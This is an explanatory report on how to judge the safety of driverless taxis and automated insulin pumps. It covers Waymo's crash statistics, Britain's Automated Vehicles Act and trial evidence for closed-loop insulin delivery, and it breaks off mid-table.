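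In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked how many miles it would take to show that self-driving cars are reliable. The simplest case is a car that has had no fatal crashes. If people have fatal crashes at a rate of r per mile, the chance that they would have none in N miles is e^(−rN). This falls to 5 percent when rN is about 3, so the car needs about 3/r miles without a fatal crash to show that it does better.

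The number of miles needed to compare driverless taxis with human drivers on fatal crashes depends on the benchmark. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the American death rate as about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, which would require 210 to 270 million miles. But those figures count deaths rather than vehicles involved, and they include freeways. Teoh and colleagues' data are a closer match, with 4,895 human involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to about 136 million miles.

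Waymo has driven twice that distance, but with two fatal crashes. At the rate of 2.2, human drivers would have had about 6 over the same 271.3 million miles. The chance of 2 or fewer at that average is about 6 percent, which narrowly misses the usual standard of 5 percent or less. With no further fatal crashes, Waymo would have met that standard at about 286 million miles, but a third raises the distance to about 350 million. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the company adds about 50 million miles a quarter, so it may soon be able to show that its cars have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers.

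A car that is only slightly safer would need far more driving. Let d be the true reduction in fatal crashes. The number of fatal crashes that people would have over the necessary distance is roughly

(1.645 + 0.842 × √(1 − d))² / d².

The constants allow a 5 percent chance of finding a benefit that does not exist and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. Dividing the result by 2.2 per 100 million miles gives the distance.

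| True reduction in fatal crashes | Miles needed | Time at 200 million miles a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 290 million | about 1.5 years |
| 50% | 900 million | about 4.5 years |
| 20% | 6.5 billion | about 33 years |

Serious-injury crashes are about ten times as common as fatal ones, so they show much sooner whether driverless taxis are safer than human drivers. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) made the same argument when Waymo had only 6.1 million miles of supervised driving to analyze. The current mileage is enough to establish that Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on city streets in the places where Waymo operates. Fewer deaths are also likely, since most things that prevent serious injuries prevent deaths too, but the data cannot yet show how large that reduction is. The data also cannot show whether the latest software is as good as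 earlier versions, because Waymo's figures combine all of them.

### Mileage, empty cars and remote staff

Waymo supplies its own mileage figures, and even the IIHS study relies on them. However, the company would have had to overstate its mileage by a factor of 5.6 to hide an injury rate as high as that of human drivers. It also has to report its crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate if reports seem to be missing.

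*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares driverless cars with human drivers by which vehicle hit which, so it does not need mileage data. Jang used a language model to classify crashes of driverless cars, mostly Waymos, from 2021 to 2024. In the more severe rear-end crashes between human drivers, a car is as likely to hit the one in front as to be hit from behind. The driverless cars hit the vehicle in front only about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them from behind. Jang found no sign that abrupt braking by the driverless cars explained this pattern, and the IIHS data show that other vehicles rear-end Waymos no more often per mile than they rear-end human drivers.

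Empty cars are a more serious complication, because about half of the Waymos in the crashes that IIHS counted had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang found that 66 percent of comparable crashes of human-driven cars injured someone, against 28 percent of the driverless cars' crashes. The figure was 44 percent for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap. They do not explain the drop in airbag deployments, because a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

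Those empty miles also add traffic. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If half of all its miles are empty, its injury crashes per mile with a passenger are twice the published rate. That is still 64 percent below the human rate, and the comparison is harsh on Waymo because human taxi drivers also drive empty miles.

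The benchmark excludes freeways because Waymo has driven relatively little on them. In the cities that IIHS studied, 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways. Freeways need their own comparison because crashes there are rarer but happen at higher speeds. To match the police data, Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touched its car, which can leave out harm that a slow or hesitant taxi helps to cause. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

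Waymo's cars can also request help from a person in a remote office when a situation is confusing. These remote assistants respond to the car's requests but do not watch the road for emergencies, so they cannot be the reason a car brakes in time for a pedestrian. Critics question whether cars that use such help are really autonomous, but for safety, the assistants' role matters more than the label. Because the published crash rate reflects the cars and their remote staff together, it would be a poorer guide to future safety if Waymo cut those staff or made them cover many more cars.

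The average human driver is the right benchmark for judging whether replacing today's drivers would reduce harm. But that average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so beating it does not show that the computer drives as well as a careful person could, which is closer to the standard British law will set. Waymo has tested its software in simulations of fatal crashes that happened to human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. It reports avoiding every crash when the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the software can outperform more than just the worst drivers, but they depend on Waymo's own reconstructions of the crashes.

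### One fault in thousands of cars

When a human driver misunderstands a traffic rule, the mistake usually affects only that person's driving. Thousands of Waymos run the same software, so they may all make the same mistake on the same day. This is a common-cause failure, like a calibration error that disables all four of a reactor's sensors.

Drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations of this rule by Waymo's driverless taxis, and Atlanta's public schools recorded 6. In one Austin case, a taxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 and said it had finished updating their software in mid-November. NHTSA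 says that most of the incidents it knows of happened after the update, and in November 2026 it began to examine whether the fix had worked. Waymo replied that it has not received a school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

Crash rates include these violations only when the car hits something. The 25 cases don't show whether Waymos pass stopped buses more often than people do, since that would require a count of how often each encounters one. But they show that a company can have an excellent crash record and still have trouble correcting dangerous driving behavior. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a similar problem, which led to a recall that June after several Waymos drove past closed ramps into work sites.

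A driverless taxi can also cause harm by stopping. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports that a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. It adds that federal crash data rarely include such delays, so a death caused by a late ambulance would usually not be counted against the taxi.

In December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymos stalled at once, waiting at intersections for remote staff to confirm that they could proceed. If 1,000 cars needed confirmation at the same time, with 50 people on duty and each answer taking 30 seconds, the last car would wait ten minutes, possibly in the path of a fire engine. On an ordinary day the same staff would answer almost immediately, so a record from ordinary days is a poor guide to this risk.

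Shared software also lets a company correct a mistake in every car overnight, while nobody can retrain every human driver. But an update can also introduce a new fault in every car. The statistics do not cover that possibility, because the confidence interval for serious crashes assumes that crashes are independent and that future software will behave like past software. Operators can limit the danger by releasing an update to a small part of the fleet first and by testing how the whole fleet responds to a blackout.

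### Cruise and the other companies

Waymo's main rival in San Francisco was Cruise, which belonged to General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Pulling over is normally safe after a crash, but the computer had misclassified the type of crash. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look. Cruise had given the car a fixed response to a collision without making sure that it could detect when that response was dangerous.

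Cruise stopped its driverless service that month. NHTSA later reached a settlement with the company, known as a consent order, over its failure to report the crash fully. Incomplete reporting is a problem for every study of driverless cars, because researchers depend on crash descriptions written by the companies. Jang found that the language model's classifications reflected the companies' point of view. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified this from the descriptions in only 7.

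Waymo's results do not carry over to other driverless cars. The IIHS researchers judged Cruise's car to be a likely or possible main contributor in 22 percent of its driverless crashes, against 16 percent for Waymo. They could not compare crash rates because neither Cruise nor Zoox published the necessary mileage. Zoox's cars had 10 crashes through 2024 that people would or might have reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require every operator to report mileage by month and place.

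Self-driving software varies widely in quality. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware Universe, a freely available Level 4 system, in simulations and on a test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver, and had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested.

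American investigators have several cases open. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a 9-year-old crossing the street in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating that crash and the school-bus violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the Santa Monica crash and an incident the same month in which a Waymo passed a school bus in Austin. NHTSA's investigations of Tesla's FSD involve cars with a human driver supervising.

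Avride, a smaller company that operates in Texas, came under investigation in May 2026 after 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The Machine Record reports that Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to stop for slow or stationary vehicles, and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. In August, Avride recalled all 223 affected cars to update their software. The company says its incidents per mile have steadily fallen, but outsiders would need its mileage figures to check this.

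## Britain's legal test for a car that drives itself

Crash records can show whether a driverless car is safer than human drivers, but someone has to decide how safe it must be to be allowed on public roads. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out how Great Britain will decide this and changes who is responsible when such a car injures someone.

### How a car becomes legally self-driving

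A car passes the Act's self-driving test if its maker intends it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means equipment controls the car and nobody is monitoring it in order to step in immediately. Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's supervised FSD would fail however well they drove, because they rely on a driver who watches the road. The law firm Slaughter and May's guide, *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, draws the same conclusion about "hands off, eyes on" steering.

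The other two requirements allow for some risk. Parliament defined driving "safely" as driving "to an acceptably safe standard", and driving "legally" as driving with an "acceptably low risk" of breaking a traffic rule. The transport secretary consults a statement of safety principles to judge what is acceptable. The Act requires these principles to aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers".

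The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without self-driving cars. Self-driving cars could meet the first aim without meeting this one. If they crashed 20 percent less per mile but led people to travel 30 percent more miles, there would be 4 percent more crashes.

If a car passes the test, the transport secretary can authorize it and make a company answerable for how it drives. Some authorized cars will have a "user in charge", who can take over if necessary. A licensed operator will oversee the journeys of cars without one.

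The transport secretary cannot authorize any car until the safety principles take effect. The Department for Transport published a draft for consultation in June 2026 (*Automated vehicles*, 2026), and the consultation closed on September 9 (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). The final version must go before Parliament. As of July, the government also still had to write the detailed rules on authorization, operator licensing and monitoring (Gardner, *UN automated driving regulation*, 2026).

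Companies can start carrying passengers sooner under a separate permit. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that several companies hoped to launch in London by the end of the year, which could make it the first European city with a fully driverless passenger service. The government grants the permits, but London's transport authority must consent. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's complex streets.

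### A driving test instead of a crash target

The ten draft principles mostly describe good driving. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably, interact safely with emergency services and stay within the conditions it was designed for.

Some people had asked the government to set a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport rejected this because British trials will for some time be too small to give statistically significant results, and because police collision data are unreliable in some areas. The objection is sound when deciding whether to approve a new car, since Waymo's record shows that even a very safe fleet must drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate that it has fewer fatal crashes than people.

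The department argues instead that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This is less convincing, because a driving test reveals less about software than about a person. An examiner can infer a lot from half an hour with a learner, since someone who stops for one school bus will almost certainly stop for the next. Software can pass a set of test maneuvers and still fail in a situation that a person would consider similar, and every copy will then fail in the same way.

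Judging how a car drives reveals some dangers that don't show up in crash statistics. Waymo's taxis illegally passed stopped school buses while their injury rate was far below that of human drivers, and a regulator applying the British principles could object before a car hit a child. The government therefore needs both kinds of evidence, and the Act provides for this by requiring an annual public report on how well authorized cars perform.

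One of the draft principles is that comparisons with human drivers should come from similar places and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. British roads have less than half as many deaths per mile as American ones, so a car could be safer than the average American driver and still be more dangerous than the average British one.

### One car, several thresholds

The average driver is the least demanding of the human benchmarks. Britain's law commissions, which drew up the proposals behind the Act, found that all their respondents wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but that opinions differed beyond that.

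Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) held that licensing automated driving systems is justifiable only if they can be expected to cause less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". The commission did not say which human drivers or cars to use as the comparison. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) sets a stricter engineering benchmark, a "state of the art human-driven vehicle", presumably one with features like emergency braking.

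German regulations are no clearer. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, point out that one passage accepts a car as safe as typical local traffic, while another requires evidence that it is safer. A few passages, read literally, allow no danger at all. The researchers found the British Act the most consistent of the laws they compared, although it does not define risk either.

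A United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved global rules for automated driving on June 24, 2026. The rules require automated driving to be at least as safe as that of "a competent and careful human driver", nearly the same words as the British Act. Manufacturers must provide evidence of this from simulations, track tests, road trials and audits of how they manage safety.

On July 30, the United Nations (2026) sent countries formal notice of the new global rules for driverless vehicles, in the version that Britain and most European countries would use. Countries have six months to object, and this version will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had predicted that the rules would take effect in about a month. A parallel version covers other countries, including the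 United States, but each country has to put it into effect through its own rulemaking (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. Those standards did not address automated driving systems when Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) reviewed them, and the guidance that NHTSA began updating in July 2026 is voluntary. Some states require permits, but federal regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong, through investigations and recalls. This approach exposes the public to untested cars, but it has also produced most of the world's evidence on driverless safety, including the Waymo studies that the British government cites in its consultation.

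An invented example shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Suppose careful drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles and drunk or distracted drivers have 22. If careful drivers account for 90 percent of all miles, the average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 22 = 4. A self-driving car with 3 injury crashes per million miles would meet a threshold set at the average but not one set at the rate for careful drivers.

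| Threshold | Crashes per million miles to compare with | Result for a car with 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 4 | Passes |
| Positive balance of risks, compared with all human driving | 4 | Passes |
| Positive balance of risks, compared with people in the newest cars | 2.5 (assumed) | Fails |
| Careful and competent driver (Britain, United Nations) | 2 | Fails |
| US federal standards | none | The company may sell it |

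In practice, British and UN regulators would look at how the car behaves and at the company's safety case, so they might not discover that the car's crash rate is 3.

### The case for not waiting

If everyone in the example switched to the new car, injury crashes would fall by a quarter, but the British threshold would prevent that. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, made the best-known argument against such delays in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

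RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of Kalra and Groves's 500 scenarios. In one, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020 and are 10 percent safer than human drivers. They become 90 percent safer by 2035, account for 80 percent of American driving after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040. People adopt them faster, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Kalra and Groves found no scenario in which waiting saved more lives in the long run.

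Very little of this benefit comes from the first, mediocre cars. With 37,000 road deaths a year, cars that are 10 percent safer and drive 5 percent of all miles save about 185 lives annually, while cars that are 90 percent safer and drive 80 percent of miles save about 26,600. The argument therefore depends on early sales making the cars good and common sooner.

Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that self-driving cars would improve quickly without widespread use, but Waymo's have since done roughly that. Waymo achieved its low crash rates within 271 million driverless miles, less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year. Regulators therefore do not have to allow large numbers of mediocre cars to get good ones later. But Waymo learned from running a real service, which supports letting companies start on a small scale, as Britain's permits do. Kalra and Groves's model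 is also still a good reason not to wait for perfect cars.

Kalra herself warned that a backlash against one crash could bring the industry to a halt, and concluded that the right threshold probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. By RAND's two totals, launching early would still save more lives on average than waiting, unless it carried more than a 47 percent chance of a disaster that kept the cars off the road until after 2070. This assumes that waiting carries no such risk. In the one real test so far, the effect on the industry was milder. Cruise stopped its driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, but Waymo kept expanding.

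Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and says he had no influence on the work.

### Who gains and who loses

Total crashes can also fall while some drivers become worse off. In the example, a careful driver who switches to the new car goes from 2 injury crashes per million miles to 3, while a drunk driver goes from 22 to 3. If only the drunk and distracted drivers switched, the average would fall to 2.1, compared with 3 if everybody did. A taxi service that mainly carried people home from bars would come close to this. However, no carmaker can sell only to bad drivers, and most people do not think they are bad drivers. Britain's threshold protects careful drivers from buying a car that drives worse than they do, but it also gives up the benefit of having the car drive instead of a drunk driver.

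Pedestrians and cyclists have less choice about sharing the road with self-driving cars. Suppose that 600 vehicle occupants and 400 pedestrians and cyclists die on a country's roads each year. If self-driving cars halved the first number and raised the second by a quarter, total deaths would fall from 1,000 to 800, but 100 more pedestrians and cyclists would die.

Software could cause such a shift without anyone intending it. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) says that methods for planning a car's path often weigh the car's own safety against travel time, and can ignore the danger to others. For example, a car might pass close to a cyclist to stay well clear of a truck. Waymo's injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists have fallen at least as much as its injury crashes overall, so its record shows no such trade-off.

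Under the British draft, cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This goes further than requiring a positive balance of risks, though regulators will have to decide what counts as disproportionate. The German commission addressed a narrower case, ruling that in an unavoidable accident, people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those not involved.

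### How safe people want the cars to be

Most people want self-driving cars to be more than slightly safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed residents of Tianjin, China, for a 2019 paper and concluded that people would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. By Waymo's own figures, human drivers have injury crashes at about 5.6 times the rate of its cars, which already exceeds that threshold.

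Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, examined why people demand so much safety from self-driving cars, using three studies with 4,566 participants. People wanted more safety from a computer than from a human driver. They also overestimated how safely they drove, and the safer they thought they were, the more safety they demanded. This is understandable if they compare the car with their own driving, but most of them cannot be as far above average as they believe.

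The British government tested the wording of its standard, "careful and competent", in six public workshops. Participants moderately supported it, and supported it more when they learned that it was a higher standard than the average driver meets. In an earlier government consultation, 56 percent of respondents favored the standard and 39 percent opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one.

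These survey answers are a poor guide to where the legal threshold should be, because respondents do not have to weigh extra safety against the crashes that happen while they wait for it. The answers are more useful for predicting a backlash. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a finding that pedestrians and cyclists view self-driving cars more favorably than drivers do, so the people with the least choice about the risk may not be the most opposed to it.

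### From the person in the seat to the company

Suppose a woman is reading in the driver's seat of an authorized car when it runs a red light and hits a cyclist. If the car were an ordinary one, prosecutors could charge her with careless or dangerous driving. The Act gives her immunity from such charges while the car is driving itself. She still has to insure the car and make sure children wear seat belts, and she is responsible for her own driving if she takes over.

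The authorized company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must ensure that the car continues to pass the self-driving test. Regulators can fine it, order changes or withdraw the authorization. The company does not automatically take on the driver's criminal liability, but the Act makes it a crime to give false or misleading safety information, with a more serious offense if someone dies or is seriously injured. A cyclist injured because of a software error does not have to prove whose fault the error was. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

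This arrangement addresses a problem that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and its makers, even when that person had little control over what happened. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

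A later prosecution partly fits the idea. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept misclassifying her, and Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Vasquez had been looking at a phone and could probably have prevented the crash, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a computer drive for hours, a task people do badly.

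The Act would not have protected Vasquez, because a car with a safety driver is not legally self-driving. It also does not protect people who supervise systems like FSD, even though they face the same problem. It does bar companies from marketing such systems in ways that could make drivers think they don't need to pay attention.

The remaining danger for users in charge comes when the car hands back control. An authorized car can signal the user to resume driving, and the user's immunity ends when the warning period does. The Act requires the period to be long enough for the user to prepare, and requires the car to cope safely if nobody responds. Suppose regulators approved a ten-second warning, and the woman who had been reading took the wheel in time but needed another five seconds to understand a busy junction. If she hit someone in those five seconds, she could again face prosecution,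 even though the computer had put her in that situation.

The draft safety principles leave takeovers to other rules. Those rules could follow the German commission, which called for cars that record who was in control and almost never need an emergency handover.

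## Insulin pumps that set their own dose

Someone who takes over from an automated insulin pump usually has much more time than someone who takes over from a self-driving car. Blood glucose changes over minutes and hours, whereas a driver may have only seconds to understand a busy junction. The pump also leaves more decisions to its user than the car does.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin because their immune system has destroyed the cells that produce it. Insulin moves glucose from the blood into the body's cells. Without it, glucose builds up and acids called ketones can poison the blood within hours (ketoacidosis). Years of high glucose damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Too much insulin can make glucose fall so low that the person becomes confused, passes out or dies. Many times a day, patients have to choose a dose that avoids both dangers and deliver it by injection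 or pump.

An automated pump does much of the dosing in a closed loop. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes, and an algorithm uses the readings to adjust how much insulin the pump delivers. Later readings show the insulin's effect, and the algorithm adjusts the dose again without human input. *Closed-loop therapy* (Royston, Hovorka and Boughton, 2025) describes systems that automate part of the dosing as the standard of care for type 1 diabetes.

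### One breakfast

Food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it. Bread can start to raise glucose within about 15 minutes, while insulin delivered under the skin takes an hour or more to reach full effect and keeps working for several hours. The sensor adds a delay of several minutes because it measures the fluid under the skin instead of the blood. The pump cannot take insulin back, so if it has delivered too much, it can only stop delivery while the excess wears off.

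Suppose a patient needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, and one unit lowers her glucose by 50 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). At 8:00 her glucose is at its target of 110, and she eats 30 grams of carbohydrate. If she enters the meal into the pump, it delivers three units immediately. If she doesn't, the algorithm has to infer the meal from her glucose. At 8:30 the sensor reads 150 and rising.

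A predictive controller now forecasts her glucose for several possible doses and scores each forecast. In this invented example, the score is the sum of the squared distances from the target of 110, and distances below it count ten times as much.

| Extra insulin | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 4 hours | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 | 190 | 22,600 |
| 1 unit | 190 | 170 | 140 | 10,900 |
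| 2 units | 180 | 140 | 90 | 9,800 |
| 3 units | 170 | 110 | 40 | 52,600 |

The controller chooses two units. Without the extra weight on low glucose, three units would score 8,500, better than one unit, even though a glucose of 40 could make her pass out. The controller delivers only the first few minutes' share of the two units, then forecasts again when the next reading arrives. As more glucose from the bread reaches her blood, the forecasts rise and the controller adds the third unit, so she gets the same three units, but more than half an hour late.

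*The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this delay in 20 Italian adolescents, who ate breakfasts with 30 grams of carbohydrate, six times with an announcement and six times without.

| Average result | Announced | Not announced |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in glucose after 2 hours | 31 mg/dL | 72 mg/dL |
| Highest glucose | 182 mg/dL | 226 mg/dL |
| Rise in glucose after 4 hours | 2 mg/dL | 5 mg/dL |
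| Share of the 4 hours between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 83% | 67% |
| Share of the 4 hours below 70 mg/dL | 2.5% | 0.4% |

The pumps handled the unannounced breakfasts safely but slowly. The announced breakfasts led to more low glucose, perhaps because a dose based on a carbohydrate count can be too large. But the breakfasts were small, with 30 grams of carbohydrate, and a plate of pasta may contain two or three times as much.

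Half of the adolescents used a Tandem pump with a predictive controller, which forecasts glucose up to half an hour ahead. The others used Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, whose controller reacts to how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. In the two hours after unannounced meals, glucose rose by 87 mg/dL with the predictive controller and by 56 mg/dL with the reactive one. This does not prove that the reactive controller works better, because the two groups were different people with different sensors, and the researchers did not assign the pumps at random.

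Some algorithms try to recognize a meal from the shape of the glucose curve. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of such methods, many of them computer simulations. The methods typically took 25 to 40 minutes to detect a meal and caught 88 percent of meals, and 93 percent of their detections were correct. For someone who eats three times a day, that is roughly one false detection every five days. A pump that doses for a meal nobody ate can cause dangerously low blood sugar.

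### What the patient and doctor still decide

The most common systems are *hybrid*, which means they depend on the user to announce meals. According to *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, developers first tried full automation but turned to the hybrid design because glucose rose too much after meals. A *fully closed* system needs no announcements, although *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) notes that people disagree about the term. Some use it for any system that handles meals by itself, even if the user still has to announce exercise.

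| Decision | Hybrid system | Fully closed system |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin overnight and between meals | Computer | Computer |
| Insulin for meals | Patient enters the carbohydrates or a rough meal size | Computer |
| Glucose target | Patient and doctor, within limits | Usually patient and doctor, within limits |
| Exercise | Patient announces it, and may eat first | Computer, though patients may still need to step in |
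| Illness | Patient checks for ketones and may need a doctor's advice | The same |
| Failed sensor or blocked tube | Patient | Patient |

The glucose target is a personal judgment because a lower one reduces long-term damage but leaves less margin before glucose falls too low. Someone who lives alone or doesn't feel it when their glucose drops may want a higher target. *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* describes a British trial of a fully closed system in which users could set the target anywhere from about 80 to 200 mg/dL. They could also press "Boost" or "Ease Off" to temporarily raise or lower insulin delivery.

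Exercise makes automatic dosing difficult because active muscles take up glucose quickly while insulin delivered an hour earlier is still working. A person who plans to run at 6:00 can enter this in the pump at 5:00, but a computer that relies on glucose readings can't detect the run until glucose has started to fall.

Doctors and nurses help choose the system, enter the starting settings that many systems need, and teach patients to recognize equipment failures.

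### What the trials found

Researchers can randomly assign people to an automated insulin pump or another treatment and measure their glucose for weeks or months. The two groups should be alike on average, so researchers don't have to adjust for differences between them. Driverless taxis are harder to test this way, so researchers have to adjust for differences in roads and drivers. In a crossover trial, each person tries both treatments and serves as their own comparison. The usual outcome is time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

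*Efficacy of automated insulin delivery systems in people with type 1 diabetes* (Stahl-Pehe, Shokri-Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) combined 46 randomized trials with 4,113 participants in a network meta-analysis, which also compares treatments indirectly. For example, if one trial finds that A beats B by 10 points and another finds that B beats C by 5, A should beat C by about 15. The table shows the gain in time in range over ordinary pump therapy. Advanced hybrid systems also give automatic correction doses when glucose is high.

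| System | Gain in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 19.7 | 13.2 to 26.1 | Moderate |
| Advanced hybrid | 24.1 | 18.2 to 29.9 | Moderate |
| Fully closed | 25.5 | 11.1 to 39.9 | High |

A gain of 24 percentage points is almost six more hours in range each day. The "high" rating for fully closed systems seems too generous, because it rests on a single trial whose participants had been in range only 32 percent of the time at the start. Stahl-Pehe and colleagues do not consider the apparent advantage of fully closed systems over advanced hybrid ones well established. They also found signs that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

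Individual trials show smaller gains. *Closed-loop systems* lists five trials of two commercial systems in which time in range improved by about 7 to 12 points. The gains are probably smaller mainly because the comparison group in most of these trials could already see continuous sensor readings and adjust their own doses. Suppose a sensor adds 12 points to ordinary pump therapy and automation adds another 12. The measured gain would be 12 points in a trial where everyone has a sensor, but 24 points in a comparison with ordinary pump therapy. Only 5 of the 46 trials in the network used ordinary pump therapy as the comparison, so the larger figure depends heavily on indirect evidence.

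Trial results also depend on who takes part. *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems* (Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 trials and reported the time in range that people reached, rather than how much it improved. Time in range averaged 71 percent in trials of adults and 64 percent in trials of children and adolescents. The MiniMed 780G had the highest average among adults, 74 percent, and the lowest among young people, 59 percent. The ranking of systems therefore reflects the participants at least as much as the pumps. The review left out pregnant women, hospital patients and people with highly unstable diabetes, so its averages may not apply to them.

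### Severe lows are too rare for most trials

The evidence on dangerously low glucose is weaker. Stahl-Pehe and colleagues found that hybrid systems reduced time below 70 mg/dL by about 3.5 percentage points compared with ordinary pump therapy, but rated the certainty as low. They found no convincing difference in time below 54 mg/dL, where low glucose is more dangerous. In *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, people who started with fairly good glucose control spent 4.8 percentage points less time below 70 mg/dL with an early hybrid system than with injections.

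A severe low is an episode of low blood sugar in which the person needs someone else's help. The five trials from *Closed-loop systems* had 432 participants in total. There were 7 severe lows and 4 cases of ketoacidosis with automated pumps, and 6 severe lows and no ketoacidosis with the comparison treatments. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and neither shows that automation prevents these emergencies.

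Only very large trials could settle the question. If people have 2 severe lows per 100 years of ordinary treatment and an automated pump halves that rate, a trial would need about 2,400 patient-years in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The 46 trials in the network had 4,113 participants in total, most of whom took part for much less than a year. Randomized trials have shown that automation improves everyday glucose control, but emergencies, like deaths in driverless taxis, are so rare that measuring automation's effect on them takes much more data.

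### Taking the patient out of mealtimes

The newest trials test whether the computer can handle meals without being told about them. In *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) trained 73 adults on an open-source system, then randomly assigned half of them to stop announcing meals for 12 weeks. In *Diabetes Dialogue*, Bellini (2026) describes a trial of MiniMed's new Vivera algorithm in 24 adults, who announced every meal for three weeks and none for another three. In *Bihormonal fully closed-loop glucose control in adolescents with Type 1 diabetes*, Booijink, de Haan and colleagues (2026) tested a Dutch pump that delivers insulin and glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

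| Trial | Compared with | Time in range, fully closed | Time in range, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
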